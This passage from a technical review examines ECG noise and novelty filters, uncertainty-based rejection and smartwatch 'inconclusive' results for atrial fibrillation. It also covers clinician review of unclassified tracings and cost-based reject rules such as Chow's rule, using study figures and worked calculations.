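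The uncertainty methods did better than the filters on these two groups and worse on the other two. They measure disagreement between runs about the familiar diagnoses, so they can respond to an ECG that falls between two diagnoses even if its overall shape is unremarkable. But they fail when every run gives the same wrong answer. Small differences in the table mean little because the researchers used the test results to pick the best configuration for each column. In the 2025 study, Deep SVDD scored 0.692 on heart attacks, compared with 0.665 for masked anomaly detection. A year later, Deep SVDD scored 0.673 and masked anomaly detection 0.697.

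These AUCs also support the suspicion that differences between countries inflated the results of Barandas and colleagues, who used familiar ECGs from China and unfamiliar ones from Germany. When both groups came from PTB-XL, the deep ensemble's epistemic score reached an AUC of 0.69 for both heart attacks and hypertrophy, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 in their test. The studies differ in other ways, including ensemble size, so the change of source may not explain the whole gap.

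The near-perfect results on unusable signals come from only 15 people, and other tests have been less favourable. In *Deep learning method for ECG signal quality assessment*, Fleury, Dubois and colleagues trained a network on Holter recordings and tested it on segments that over-represented difficult cases, such as severe noise combined with extra beats. The network separated clean segments from noisy ones well, with an F1 score of 88.0% for noise of either grade, but its score for uninterpretable noise alone was 55.7%. To avoid rejecting usable recordings, a filter has to make the harder distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable noise.

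Results may also get worse with a new recorder. Kalpande, Sahu and Lone (2025), in *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources*, identified noisy segments with 99.7% accuracy within BUT QDB, where calling every segment clean would have been 97% accurate. Accuracy averaged 91.1% when they trained on one of their datasets and tested on another.

### Testing the filter and the diagnostic network together

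A filter that ranks recordings well could still make the whole system worse if it rejects ECGs that the diagnostic network would have classified correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tested the filter followed by the diagnostic network on PTB-XL, again withholding one disease group at a time. They added electrode-movement noise from the noise stress test to about 16.5% of the recordings, at levels estimated from the unusable parts of BUT QDB.

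A decision counted as correct if the system rejected an ECG that had added noise or an unseen disease, or if it accepted a suitable ECG and got all four remaining labels right. Deep SVDD followed by a small diagnostic network raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over the same network without rejection. The table compares this combination with the uncertainty methods, each at the threshold that gave it the most correct decisions. Energy is in millijoules (mJ) per ten-second recording.

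| Withheld group | Correct, Deep SVDD | Correct, dropout | Correct, ensemble | Energy, Deep SVDD | Energy, dropout | Energy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 6.99 | 52.53 | 17.51 |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 6.76 | 52.53 | 17.51 |
| ST/T changes | 61.6% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 5.43 | 52.53 | 8.76 |
| Heart attack | 62.6% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 1.93 | 52.53 | 8.76 |

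The three systems made correct decisions at similar rates, but Deep SVDD rejected fewer recordings (22% to 35%) than dropout (28.5% to 47.5%) or the ensemble (26.5% to 41.5%).

More than a third of decisions were still wrong, and a hypothetical example with a similar error rate shows how such errors can arise. Suppose 400 of 1,000 recordings are unsuitable and the diagnostic network reads 75% of the other 600 correctly. Without rejection, it makes 450 correct decisions. A filter then rejects 250 of the unsuitable recordings, which count as correct decisions, and 100 of the suitable ones. The network reads 375 of the remaining 500 suitable recordings correctly, so the total rises to 625. But 275 of the system's 650 diagnoses are wrong, including all 150 given for unsuitable recordings. The score also depends heavily on the mix of recordings, because a filter that rejected all 1,000 would make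 400 correct decisions without diagnosing anyone.

The researchers chose both the filter designs and the rejection thresholds using the test results. For each method, they searched the whole range of thresholds and reported the best one, which a hospital could do only if it already knew the correct answers. They acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. A threshold chosen on separate validation data would probably give fewer correct decisions. All three methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute figures, but a gap such as 62.6% to 62.5% is meaningless.

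### The energy cost of screening

The energy saving comes from the order of the steps. If the filter uses $E_f$ per recording, one run of the diagnostic network uses $E_c$, and the filter rejects a share $r$ of recordings, the average energy per recording is

$$E_{\text{filter}} = E_f + (1-r)E_c$$

Monte Carlo dropout with $K$ runs uses $K E_c$ whether or not it rejects the recording, because it needs all the runs to calculate the uncertainty. With heart attacks withheld, one run of the diagnostic network cost about 1.75 mJ and the filter rejected 35% of recordings. The reported total implies a filter cost of about 0.79 mJ:

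$$0.79 + 0.65 \times 1.75 \approx 1.93 \text{ mJ}, \qquad 30 \times 1.75 \approx 52.5 \text{ mJ}$$

However, this filter increases energy use from 1.75 to 1.93 mJ compared with a single run and no rejection. To save energy, it would have to use less than the runs it avoids, which here use 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.61 mJ. With a diagnostic network four times as wide, a single run used about 18.4 mJ, while the system with the heart-attack filter used about 12.6 mJ per recording. Screening therefore saves the most energy when the filter uses little energy and the diagnostic network uses a lot.

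Monte Carlo dropout with the small diagnostic network would use about 454 joules a day on the microcontroller's main processor to analyze 8,640 ten-second recordings, compared with 17 to 60 joules for the system with a filter. One published ECG patch uses 1 milliwatt in total, or about 86 joules a day, so dropout would use about five times as much energy as that device. On the chip's built-in accelerator for neural networks, dropout would use 33 joules a day, an ensemble 6 to 11, and the system with a filter 2 to 8. The case for a separate filter is therefore much weaker on a device with such an accelerator, especially when the alternative is an ensemble.

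The researchers measured the energy used by single network runs on an NXP chip and, for methods that needed several runs, multiplied by the number of runs. Their figures leave out sensing, communication and the final calculation of the scores, so they do not show how long a battery would last. Two of the four researchers work for NXP.

The study also did not test any uncertainty score that needs only one run. The diagnostic network's ordinary probability, the baseline that de Jong and colleagues recommend, would take 1.75 mJ to compute, less than any system in the table uses. In the tests by Barandas and colleagues, it did almost as well as an ensemble on heart attacks. Until someone compares this probability with a separate filter on the same recordings, it is unclear whether the filter is worth even the small amount of extra energy it uses for detecting diseases.

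### Using the diagnostic network's raw scores

Another score that needs only one run comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*. They combine the diagnostic network's raw scores $f_c$ into an "energy", a term from physics that has nothing to do with battery use here:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_c e^{f_c}$$

Low energy means that at least one diagnosis has a high raw score. Unlike the ordinary probability, energy also depends on the size of the scores. A recording with raw scores of 6, 3 and 3 has the same probabilities as one with scores of −6, −9 and −9, but their energies are −6.09 and 5.91. A suitable energy limit would accept the first recording and reject the second.

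Yu and colleagues add ReAct, which caps the values in the network's second-to-last layer. Unfamiliar inputs can produce a few extremely large values there, and the cap stops these from giving some diagnosis a high score. Neither step requires retraining the network.

They tested the method on short windows from two public arrhythmia databases, withholding some types of heartbeat from training and keeping patients in the training and test sets separate. The results varied widely:

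| Withheld heartbeats | Database | AUC, ordinary probability | AUC, energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial premature beats and right bundle branch block | MIT-BIH | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Premature ventricular beats and left bundle branch block | MIT-BIH | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Atrial premature beats | INCART | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that changes the shape of the QRS complex, accounted for 94% of the unseen beats in the first test, so that result depends almost entirely on it. The second test set contained no beats with left bundle branch block, so its result applies only to premature ventricular beats, which also have an unusual shape. Atrial premature beats usually have a normal QRS complex and stand out because they come early. The 260-millisecond windows were too short to show the interval between beats, which may explain the much lower AUC in the third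 test.

An AUC of 0.14 for the ordinary probability means that the network usually assigned higher confidence to unseen beats than to familiar ones. The energy score raised the AUC to 0.70, which is still weak and close to the best AUC of 0.71 for unseen heart attacks on PTB-XL. Yu and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.75% for this test, but this is little evidence of good detection because their version without the energy score reached 99.46% with an AUC below 0.5.

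The team chose the ReAct cap on a test set that included unseen beats, so the method, like the Technion dataset indicator, was tuned on examples of the unfamiliar inputs it was meant to detect. Even so, the score should be included in any comparison with separate filters because it takes little more computation than one run of the diagnostic network.

### What happens to a rejected recording

In the pipeline test, rejecting an ECG with an unseen disease counts as a correct decision, just as a correct diagnosis does, although the two outcomes are very different for the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected recording "remains clinically unresolved" and that a monitoring system needs a policy for repeating, transmitting or reviewing it.

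Without such a policy, a filter could do more harm than a wrong diagnosis. If a wearer has a heart attack and the device's diagnostic network never learned to recognise one, the network might, without a filter, report ST/T changes. That label would be wrong, but the abnormal finding could lead a clinician to look at the trace. A filter that discards the recording removes that chance, and the better it detects the disease, the more of these recordings it discards. If the device's summary covers only accepted recordings, it may show hours of normal rhythm from before the heart attack and falsely reassure both patient and clinician.

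Filters can also mistake a familiar but dangerous rhythm for noise. Bachi, Varanini and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Noise Indexes for an Ambulatory Electrocardiogram Database with Ventricular Arrhythmias*, trained noise detectors on two-second windows, some of them simulated. Although the team weighted the training to discourage such mistakes, the detectors labelled an average of 4.8% of clean windows with ventricular arrhythmias as noise, and 12.9% in the worst of ten test rounds.

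The error can depend on the rhythm. In *Assessing ECG signal quality indices to discriminate ECGs with artefacts*, Daluwatte, Johannesen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2016) tested published measures of signal quality on intensive care alarms. A measure of baseline drift could separate artifacts from abnormally slow rhythms but not from asystole, in which the heart stops beating for several seconds. A measure of similarity between beats worked well for all three rhythms in the study. The researchers recommend testing quality measures on databases that include arrhythmias. The BUT QDB test does not show how often the filters would reject a dangerous rhythm.

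Referring every rejected recording to a clinician would prevent any from being discarded unseen, but could create an impossible workload. At a rejection rate of 22%, one wearer would generate about 1,900 rejected recordings a day. The real rate should be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many unsuitable ECGs, but even a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of recordings would produce 86 a day. Referral would also use more energy. If sending one recording used 10 mJ, sending 35% of them would add an average of 3.5 mJ per recording, nearly twice the 1.93 mJ used for screening and diagnosis.

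A device could reduce this workload by distinguishing noise from disease, which a single anomaly score does not do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a motion sensor could help, since a rejection during vigorous movement is more likely to reflect noise. The device could also ask the wearer to sit still and record again. Movement noise should disappear, but a lasting abnormality would probably cause another rejection and justify sending the ECG to a clinician. The device would still need to keep the first recording, because a brief arrhythmia may end before the second recording begins.

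## Smartwatches that return an inconclusive result

Smartwatches already withhold ECG diagnoses on a large scale. The wearer holds a finger of the opposite hand on the watch for 30 seconds, and regulator-cleared software then reports AF, sinus rhythm or no diagnosis. In hospital studies, popular devices have given no diagnosis for about a fifth of tracings. Researchers call these tracings inconclusive or unclassified.

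Physicians can read most of the smartwatch ECGs that the software labels inconclusive, so the software withholds answers far more often than a physician would. The same watch can have a sensitivity of 88% or 69%, depending on how researchers count the inconclusive ECGs. The benefit to patients depends on who reads these ECGs afterwards.

### What triggers an unclassified result

The simplest trigger for an inconclusive result is a heart rate outside the range the watch can check. Haverkamp, Butler and Anker (2021), in *Can we trust a smartwatch ECG?*, compared the watches then available in Europe. None of them detected AF below 50 beats per minute, and most did not check for it above 120. Apple had just raised its upper limit from 120 to 150. In one example, an Apple Watch reported AF in a 56-year-old patient at 120 beats per minute. When the rate was 161, the patient still had AF, but the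 watch reported only that the rate was too high to check. About a third of new AF cases have a rate above 120, so a limit of 120 excludes many of the people the watch is meant to find.

A poor signal can also trigger an inconclusive result, and Apple has a separate message for it. Apple also uses "inconclusive" in a narrower sense, for tracings that fit neither of the two diagnoses. In *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022) cite Apple's manual, which lists pacemakers, other arrhythmias and weak signals as possible causes of an inconclusive result.

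The messages often give the wearer little help in deciding what to do next. *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence algorithm offering cross-platform detection of atrial fibrillation* (Mannhart, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2023) examined unclassified tracings from five devices. The stated reason was low quality for 13% of them, a slow heart rate for 20% and a fast one for 8%. The other 59% came with no reason, so the wearer could not tell whether to record again or see a doctor.

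These messages are not a measured uncertainty score. A heart-rate limit applies equally to clean and noisy tracings, however likely the software is to be wrong. An uncertainty score would let a hospital choose its own limit and plot accuracy against coverage. A watch with fixed messages gives only one point on that curve, and its report of AF looks the same whether the evidence was strong or marginal. The software may calculate a confidence score internally, but manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. Fixed limits are at least predictable, so a cardiologist can warn a patient in advance that the watch will not check a very fast heartbeat.

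### Two sensitivities from the same data

Racine, Strik and colleagues tested an Apple Watch on 734 patients at a hospital in Bordeaux, France, and compared each result with a 12-lead ECG. HealthDay (2022) gives the counts for all but eight patients, who had other fast rhythms:

| Rhythm on the 12-lead ECG | Patients | Watch reported AF | Watch reported sinus rhythm | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
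| AF or a related rhythm | 187 | 129 | 17 | 41 |
| Sinus rhythm | 539 | 7 | 437 | 95 |

The related rhythms are atrial flutter and atrial tachycardia, in which the atria also beat too fast but often more regularly. Researchers can leave the unclassified tracings out or count them as failures:

$$\text{Sensitivity: } \frac{129}{129+17} = 88\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{129}{187} = 69\%$$

$$\text{Specificity: } \frac{437}{437+7} = 98\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{437}{539} = 81\%$$

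The lower sensitivity equals the higher one multiplied by the coverage among patients with AF or a related rhythm, which was 78% (146 of 187). A manufacturer could therefore raise the higher sensitivity by withholding results for more of the difficult tracings, even if the watch detected no additional patients. Mannhart and colleagues call the method that gives the lower sensitivity an intention-to-diagnose analysis, because it includes everyone the device tried to diagnose.

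If nobody reads the unclassified tracings, 69% is the fairer sensitivity, since those 41 patients get no diagnosis. The lower specificity is harder to interpret because it counts 95 people who got no diagnosis as false alarms, although the watch wrongly reported AF in only seven. A missing answer and a false alarm have different consequences, so studies should report the full table.

Neither method measures how well the watch and a clinician work together. If a clinician correctly read all 41 unclassified tracings in the first row, the watch and clinician together would find 170 of the 187 patients, or 91%. They would still miss the other 17, because the watch had reported sinus rhythm and the clinician would have no reason to check those tracings.

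### Which patients get no answer

Unclassified tracings are not a random sample, which makes leaving them out more harmful. In the Bordeaux study, according to MDedge, patients whose heart had trouble conducting signals from the atria to the ventricles were 7.8 times as likely to have a "false positive" as patients without this problem. Unclassified tracings counted as false positives and made up 95 of the 102. Such conduction faults often slow the heartbeat, and a slow heart rate accounted for about a third of the study's unclassified results. The watch was therefore less likely to classify tracings from some patients with a heart problem other than AF.

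*Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* reported that the software on a Withings watch labelled 18 of 262 recordings as noise. Thirteen of these came from patients with atrial fibrillation (AF), and at most one came from the 113 patients in sinus rhythm, so the label apparently reflected the disease more than the quality of the signal. Sensitivity was 96% when the unclassified recordings were excluded and 77% when they were counted as failures.

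### Five devices in Basel

The BASEL Wearable Study tested five devices on 201 patients at a Swiss university hospital, most of them there for procedures to treat a heart rhythm problem. Each patient had a 12-lead ECG and then recorded a tracing with every device. *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) gives these results:

| Device | Unclassified | Sensitivity | Specificity |
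|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 18% | 85% | 75% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 17% | 85% | 75% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 24% | 58% | 75% |
| Fitbit Sense | 21% | 66% | 79% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 26% | 79% | 69% |

Healio's *Manual review necessary to rule out AF in one-fourth of smartwatch ECG* (2023) confirms that the sensitivities and specificities include unclassified tracings as failures. The researchers concluded that about a quarter of tracings need manual review, although the average across the five devices was 21%.

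They also report that cardiologists could determine the rhythm in 955 of 969 inconclusive tracings (99%). But the 969 must include many tracings that the software had classified, because five devices and 201 patients produce 1,005 tracings, and only about 213 of those were unclassified, based on the rates in the table. Even if the 14 tracings they could not interpret were all among the 213, the cardiologists would have determined the rhythm in about 93% of the unclassified tracings.

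Mannhart and colleagues ran a neural network on 585 tracings from 117 patients in the same project. The manufacturers' software left 116 tracings unclassified and made 13 errors on the other 469. The network left 12 unclassified and made 13 errors on the other 573. Because the network classified 104 more tracings with the same number of errors, many of the manufacturers' inconclusive results seem to have been unnecessary. Three of the researchers work for the network's maker, and the team excluded 39 patients who were missing a tracing from at least one device. *Artificial intelligence–based electrocardiogram analysis improves atrial arrhythmia detection from a smartwatch electrocardiogram*, by Chemaly, Cellier and colleagues, similarly reports that a neural network gave a diagnosis for 99% of tracings from 400 hospital patients, compared with 78% for Apple's software. Two of those researchers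 also work for the maker of the network that Mannhart and colleagues tested.

Isenegger, Mannhart and colleagues (2024) examined whether software updates had helped in *Accuracy of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection Over Time*. *Limited Progress in Smartwatch Accuracy for Atrial Fibrillation Detection Over Time* (2024) summarises the results for 247 patients over about two years, during which each device received six to 26 updates. The software left 202 of 1,235 tracings (16%) unclassified, while cardiologists left fewer than 1% unclassified. The software's unclassified rate fell from 14% to 6% for Apple and AliveCor, 18% to 10% for Samsung, 22% to 14% for Withings and 20% to 14% for Fitbit.

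None of these trends was statistically significant, but a study of 247 patients spread over two years could easily miss an improvement as large as a fall from 14% to 6%. The similar falls across all five devices do not establish that the devices themselves improved. The same patients used every device, so easier patients or more experienced staff could have lowered all five rates together.

### A watch and a ring

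The WEAR-TECH study shows how much the counting method can affect a comparison. Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring*, tested both devices on 483 patients with cardiovascular disease at three British hospitals. The CART Ring records a single-lead ECG from the finger and analyses it on a remote server.

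| Measure | Apple Watch | CART Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity, unclassified left out | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| Sensitivity, unclassified counted as failures | 69.1% | 84.6% |
| Specificity, unclassified left out | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| Specificity, unclassified counted as failures | 72.6% | 89.9% |

The devices were about equally accurate when they returned a conclusive result, but the ring did so far more often. Noise explains little of the difference. The researchers graded 51% of the watch's unclassified tracings as high quality, and the watch reported a poor recording as the reason for only 12 of 97. The test used an old version of Apple's software with an upper heart rate limit of 120 beats per minute, although that limit accounted for only eight unclassified tracings.

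The study also included 48 patients with atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, which fit neither of the watch's two diagnoses, AF and sinus rhythm. Software that recognised this would have returned an inconclusive result for all 48. The watch did so for 16, but reported AF for 10 and sinus rhythm for 22. Strik told HCPLive that smartwatch algorithms rely only on variation in the time between beats, which would explain why they can mistake a regular flutter for sinus rhythm. The ring returned an inconclusive result for only two of the 48 and classed 28 as "not AF", which was correct but could falsely reassure a patient.

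Physicians recognised flutter or atrial tachycardia in only 18 of the 48 watch tracings and 11 of the 48 ring tracings, so referring these tracings to a physician would not have solved the problem. Briosa e Gala and colleagues attribute this to the devices' heavy filtering, which can hide the P waves. To identify such a rhythm, a clinician therefore needs a 12-lead ECG as well as the referred tracing.

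### Withholding by a measured score

In *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms*, Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble to detect AF in short single-lead recordings that patients make at home without supervision. A second step assessed the uncertainty of each result and withheld those with low confidence. On the public dataset from the 2017 competition, this raised sensitivity from 83.5% to 92.8% and specificity from 98.4% to 99.7%.

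The paper's abstract does not state what share of recordings the system left unanswered, but the two sensitivities imply a minimum. Without withholding, the ensemble detected 835 of every 1,000 AF recordings. Withholding cannot increase that number, so to reach a sensitivity of 92.8%, the system can have answered at most

$$\frac{835}{0.928} \approx 900$$

of the 1,000. It therefore left at least 10% of AF recordings unanswered, and more if it withheld any correct detections. The same calculation gives a minimum of 1.3% for recordings without AF. If unanswered recordings count as failures, sensitivity is no higher than the original 83.5%.

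The improvement helps clinicians who want to trust the remaining answers. However, the team trained and tested the ensemble on different parts of the same collection, so the result does not show whether the uncertainty score would work on a new device.

### Whether recording again helps

The simplest response to an unclassified result is to repeat the recording. Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues tried this in Amsterdam with 74 patients who had come for an electric shock to restore sinus rhythm. They made 129 Apple Watch recordings, some before the treatment and some after. On the first attempt, 36 were unclassified, four because of a slow heart rate and 32 because the signal was poor or the result inconclusive. The team repeated those 32 up to twice.

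The second attempt produced 17 new conclusive results, all of them correct, judging by the published percentages. The third produced only four more, and three of these appear to have been wrong, with two false reports of AF and one missed case. The numbers are very small, but they support the researchers' advice to repeat a recording only once. A tracing that fails twice is more likely to have a lasting problem, such as extra beats or a weak signal, and each further attempt adds another chance of a wrong result.

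The patients had rested their arms and received instructions from staff. Repeating the recording might help more at home, where first attempts are probably worse, but nobody would be there to correct the wearer's poor technique.

### Who reads the unclassified tracings

Physicians can often name a rhythm when the watch cannot, but they are not always right. In Amsterdam, physicians gave a diagnosis for 34 of the 36 unclassified tracings, but the study's counts imply that only 28 of the diagnoses were correct. That is 78% of the unclassified tracings, close to the 76% (74 of 97) that physicians read correctly in WEAR-TECH. The 99% from Basel is how often cardiologists could determine a rhythm, whether or not it was the right one.

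Two physicians who read the Amsterdam tracings independently also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When unclassified tracings are counted as failures, the physicians' readings raised sensitivity from 66% to 89% and specificity from 73% to 94%. Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues write that the readings reduced accuracy, but their comparison figure excludes the unclassified tracings.

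The reader's skill makes a considerable difference. In *Accuracy in detecting atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs*, Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues (2023) asked 450 doctors and medical students to read up to 50 tracings from ten of the Basel patients. They counted an answer of "inconclusive" as a failure.

| Readers | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 26 | 72% | 92% |
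| Internal medicine residents | 95 | 68% | 86% |
| Medical students, years 4 to 6 | 250 | 54% | 65% |
| Medical students, years 1 to 3 | 66 | 44% | 58% |

Even the cardiologists did much worse than the specialists in Bordeaux, who recognised AF in 97% of patients who had it. The Swiss tracings may have been unusually hard to read, since the devices' own software was only 50% to 70% accurate on them. Readers also answered "inconclusive" in 22% of readings, about as often as the watches do, so a referral system has to provide for tracings that a human reader leaves unclassified.

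If readers with these sensitivities had reviewed the 41 unclassified tracings from Bordeaux patients with AF or a related rhythm, overall sensitivity would have risen from 69% to about 85% with the Swiss cardiologists and 79% with the youngest students. With the Bordeaux specialists, it would have reached about 90%, close to the maximum of 91%.

The study gives only weak evidence that practice helps. Among the 107 people who read all 50 tracings, median accuracy rose from 60% on the first five to 80% on the last five, but everyone saw the tracings in the same order, so the last five may have been easier.

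### The volume of tracings

Unclassified results could create more work than reports of AF. *Understanding activity and physiology at scale* describes a study that encouraged Apple Watch users to record ECGs. In their first year, 55,740 users shared 1,132,473 ECGs, and the watch reported AF in 25,402 of these ECGs. Briosa e Gala and colleagues cite an unclassified rate of 7.1% from Apple's own tests of its newer software. At that rate, about 80,000 of the shared ECGs would be unclassified, about three times the number with a report of AF. At the 20% rate found in hospitals, about 226,000 would be unclassified.

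Some services already read tracings for wearers. Badertscher, Isenegger and colleagues describe one such online clinic in *Initial findings from an online diagnostic service for smart device ECGs*. The clinic received 341 tracings between June 2023 and October 2024, and found AF in 16% and an abnormality of some kind in half. Most senders had palpitations, so these rates would be lower among wearers without symptoms.

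In the EQUAL trial in the Netherlands, two trained cardiac nurses reviewed tracings within 24 hours and discussed suspected arrhythmias with a cardiologist. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports a median of 21 tracings per patient over six months. At that rate, a clinic monitoring 1,000 patients would receive about 115 tracings a day. If it read only the unclassified fifth, it would review 23 a day but would not check any reports of AF or sinus rhythm. Doctors in the trial confirmed AF in only 20 of the 37 patients whose watches had reported it, so a clinic would need to review those tracings too. To find patients wrongly reported to be in sinus rhythm, it would have to read almost every tracing.

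## When to withhold an answer: atrial fibrillation screening and public defibrillators

When software withholds an answer on an ECG, a clinician has to spend time on it or the recording has to be repeated, but any answer the software gives may be wrong. A developer therefore has to decide how uncertain the model must be before it refers a recording. If the model's probabilities are calibrated and someone can quantify how bad each outcome is, a rule from the 1950s gives that threshold. The rule can fail badly when a recording is unlike the training data, because the model's probability is then unreliable.

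Two studies from November 2026 concern devices that must either give or withhold an answer without a cardiologist at hand. One ranked AF predictions by how much money a wrong answer would probably cost. The other tested software for public defibrillators, where no clinician is present to take over.

### Comparing the cost of an answer with the cost of a referral

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Given a smudged digit, such a machine could either risk an error by classifying it or reject it. Chow assigned a penalty to every combination of true character and decision, with a rejection penalized more than a correct reading but less than an error. The machine calculates the expected penalty for each possible answer and for a rejection, then chooses the option with the lowest. The anthology *Machine Recognition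 of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints this paper and Chow's 1970 sequel, in which rejected characters go to "rescan or manual inspection". For an ECG, the equivalents are a repeat recording and review by a cardiologist.

For AF, let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the patient has it. A missed case costs $C_M$, a false alarm $C_F$ and a referral $C_R$, while a correct answer costs nothing. The answer "no AF" then has an expected cost of $pC_M$, and the answer "AF" has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$. The software should refer when even the cheaper answer costs more than a referral:

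$$\min\{\,pC_M,\ (1-p)C_F\,\} > C_R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{C_R}{C_M} < p < 1-\frac{C_R}{C_F}$$

Suppose a missed case has a loss of 10, a false alarm 3 and a referral 1. When the probability of AF is $p = 0.05$, "no AF" has an expected loss of 0.5, so the software should give that answer. At $p = 0.30$, the expected loss is 3 for "no AF" and 2.1 for "AF", so the software should refer the patient. Referral has the lowest expected loss when $p$ lies between 1/10 and 1 − 1/3, or about 0.10 and 0.67.

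This range is centred below 0.5 because a missed case costs more than a false alarm. A range of the same width centred on 0.5 would run from about 0.22 to 0.78. At $p = 0.20$, the software would then report "no AF" at an expected cost of 2, twice the cost of a referral. With these error costs, a referral is never worthwhile if it costs more than about 2.3, so the range disappears.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the simpler case in which both errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty for a referral is a fraction $c$ of the penalty for an error, recordings with probabilities between $c$ and $1-c$ are referred. With $c = 0.2$, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A calibration error therefore changes the decision only if it moves a recording's probability across one of the limits.

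The cost of a referral should also include the reader's mistakes. If the reader has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $u$, the full cost is

$$C_R + p(1-s)C_M + (1-p)(1-u)C_F$$

The cardiologists in the Swiss reading study by Weidlich and colleagues had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With readers like these, the range of $p$ for referral shrinks from 0.10–0.67 to about 0.17–0.32. With the youngest medical students in that study (sensitivity 44%, specificity 58%), the range disappears, so the software should never refer. The Swiss tracings may have been unusually hard, and the calculation assumes that readers do equally well at every value of $p$, but a referral range that suits a cardiology department could be far too wide for a clinic without a cardiologist.

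### Why the rule fails on novel inputs

The probability $p$ applies to recordings like those in the training data. Suppose a network learned only AF and sinus rhythm, and a patient has ventricular tachycardia. The network might give a 3% probability of AF, so the rule calculates an expected loss of 0.3 for "no AF" and accepts that answer. The answer is correct, but the dangerous rhythm goes unreported, and the rule includes no loss for missing it.

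A change of population can cause a similar failure. In the screening programme, the model gave the trace an 80% probability of AF when only about 17% was warranted. The rule therefore reports AF, with an apparent expected loss of 0.6. The true expected loss is about 2.5, so the recording should have gone to a clinician.

Chow's 1957 rule requires advance knowledge of how noise alters the signal, which Chow acknowledged is usually hard to estimate realistically. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could correct for a model that is regularly overconfident about one diagnosis, but a diagnosis that isn't one of the model's classes has no threshold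 to adjust.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes a constructed example in which Chow's rule accepts every input that the best possible rule would reject. The proposed remedy combines the ordinary probability with a separate novelty score. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. It adds a term to the expected cost of an error, which is larger when recordings of this kind are more typical of novel inputs than of familiar ones. If a referral costs the same for both, one can write the rule as

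$$(1-q)\min\{\,pC_M,\ (1-p)C_F\,\} + q\,C_N > C_R$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the recording is novel, and $C_N$ is the penalty for giving a diagnosis when it is. If $C_N$ is 10, the recording with a 3% probability of AF should go to a clinician once $q$ exceeds about 7%. If $q$ is zero, the formula is the same as before.

The hard part is estimating $q$, because a developer would need to know how common novel recordings are and what they look like. An input filter such as Deep SVDD doesn't provide this information, since its score is a distance and not a probability.

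Chow's 1970 paper suggests a way to check whether the model's probabilities are correct. If they are, the expected error rate among answered recordings is the average of one minus the probability of the chosen answer. A hospital can calculate this without knowing any diagnoses, then compare it with the actual error rate in a sample that cardiologists have read. A large gap would show that the probabilities are wrong, though a small sample could easily miss a rare disease.

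### Ranking AF predictions by expected cost

Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, applied expected costs to AF screening with wearable devices. The data are optical pulse signals, not ECGs, so the study tests the ranking method more than its likely performance on an ECG device. The test set contained 15,377 segments of 25 seconds from only 24 people. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network missed 60% of the 5,797 segments with AF.

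Bench priced a false alarm at $690, the cost of a patch monitor and a physician visit. The price of a missed case was the patient's yearly risk of stroke multiplied by $44,929, the cost of treating a stroke. Three levels of stroke risk gave three cost settings, from $1,123 to $2,471 per missed case.

The costs are only as good as the probabilities behind them, so Bench first recalibrated the network's output with the Venn-Abers method, using segments from 34 other people. For each new segment, the method fits two calibration curves to these data, one on the assumption that the new segment shows AF and one on the assumption that it does not. The curves give a higher probability $p_1$ and a lower one $p_0$, which the method merges into a single value:

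$$\hat p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

For example, values of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.27. The method guarantees calibration only if the new segments resemble the calibration data. On the original test signals, it reduced the calibration error from 0.087 to 0.059.

Bench then compared two ways of choosing which predictions to withhold. The confidence rule withholds those closest to 50%, while the cost rule withholds those with the highest expected cost. For patients at the highest stroke risk, a 50% probability of AF is reported as AF, with an expected cost of $345, and a 20% probability is reported as no AF, with an expected cost of $494. The cost rule therefore withholds the 20% prediction first, although the network is more confident about it.

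The table shows the change in total cost from using the cost rule instead of the confidence rule, over the range from 10% to 100% of predictions kept. Negative numbers are savings. In the middle columns, the cost rule also uses the lowest-cost cut-off for reporting AF, while the confidence rule uses 0.5. In the last two columns, both use 0.5.

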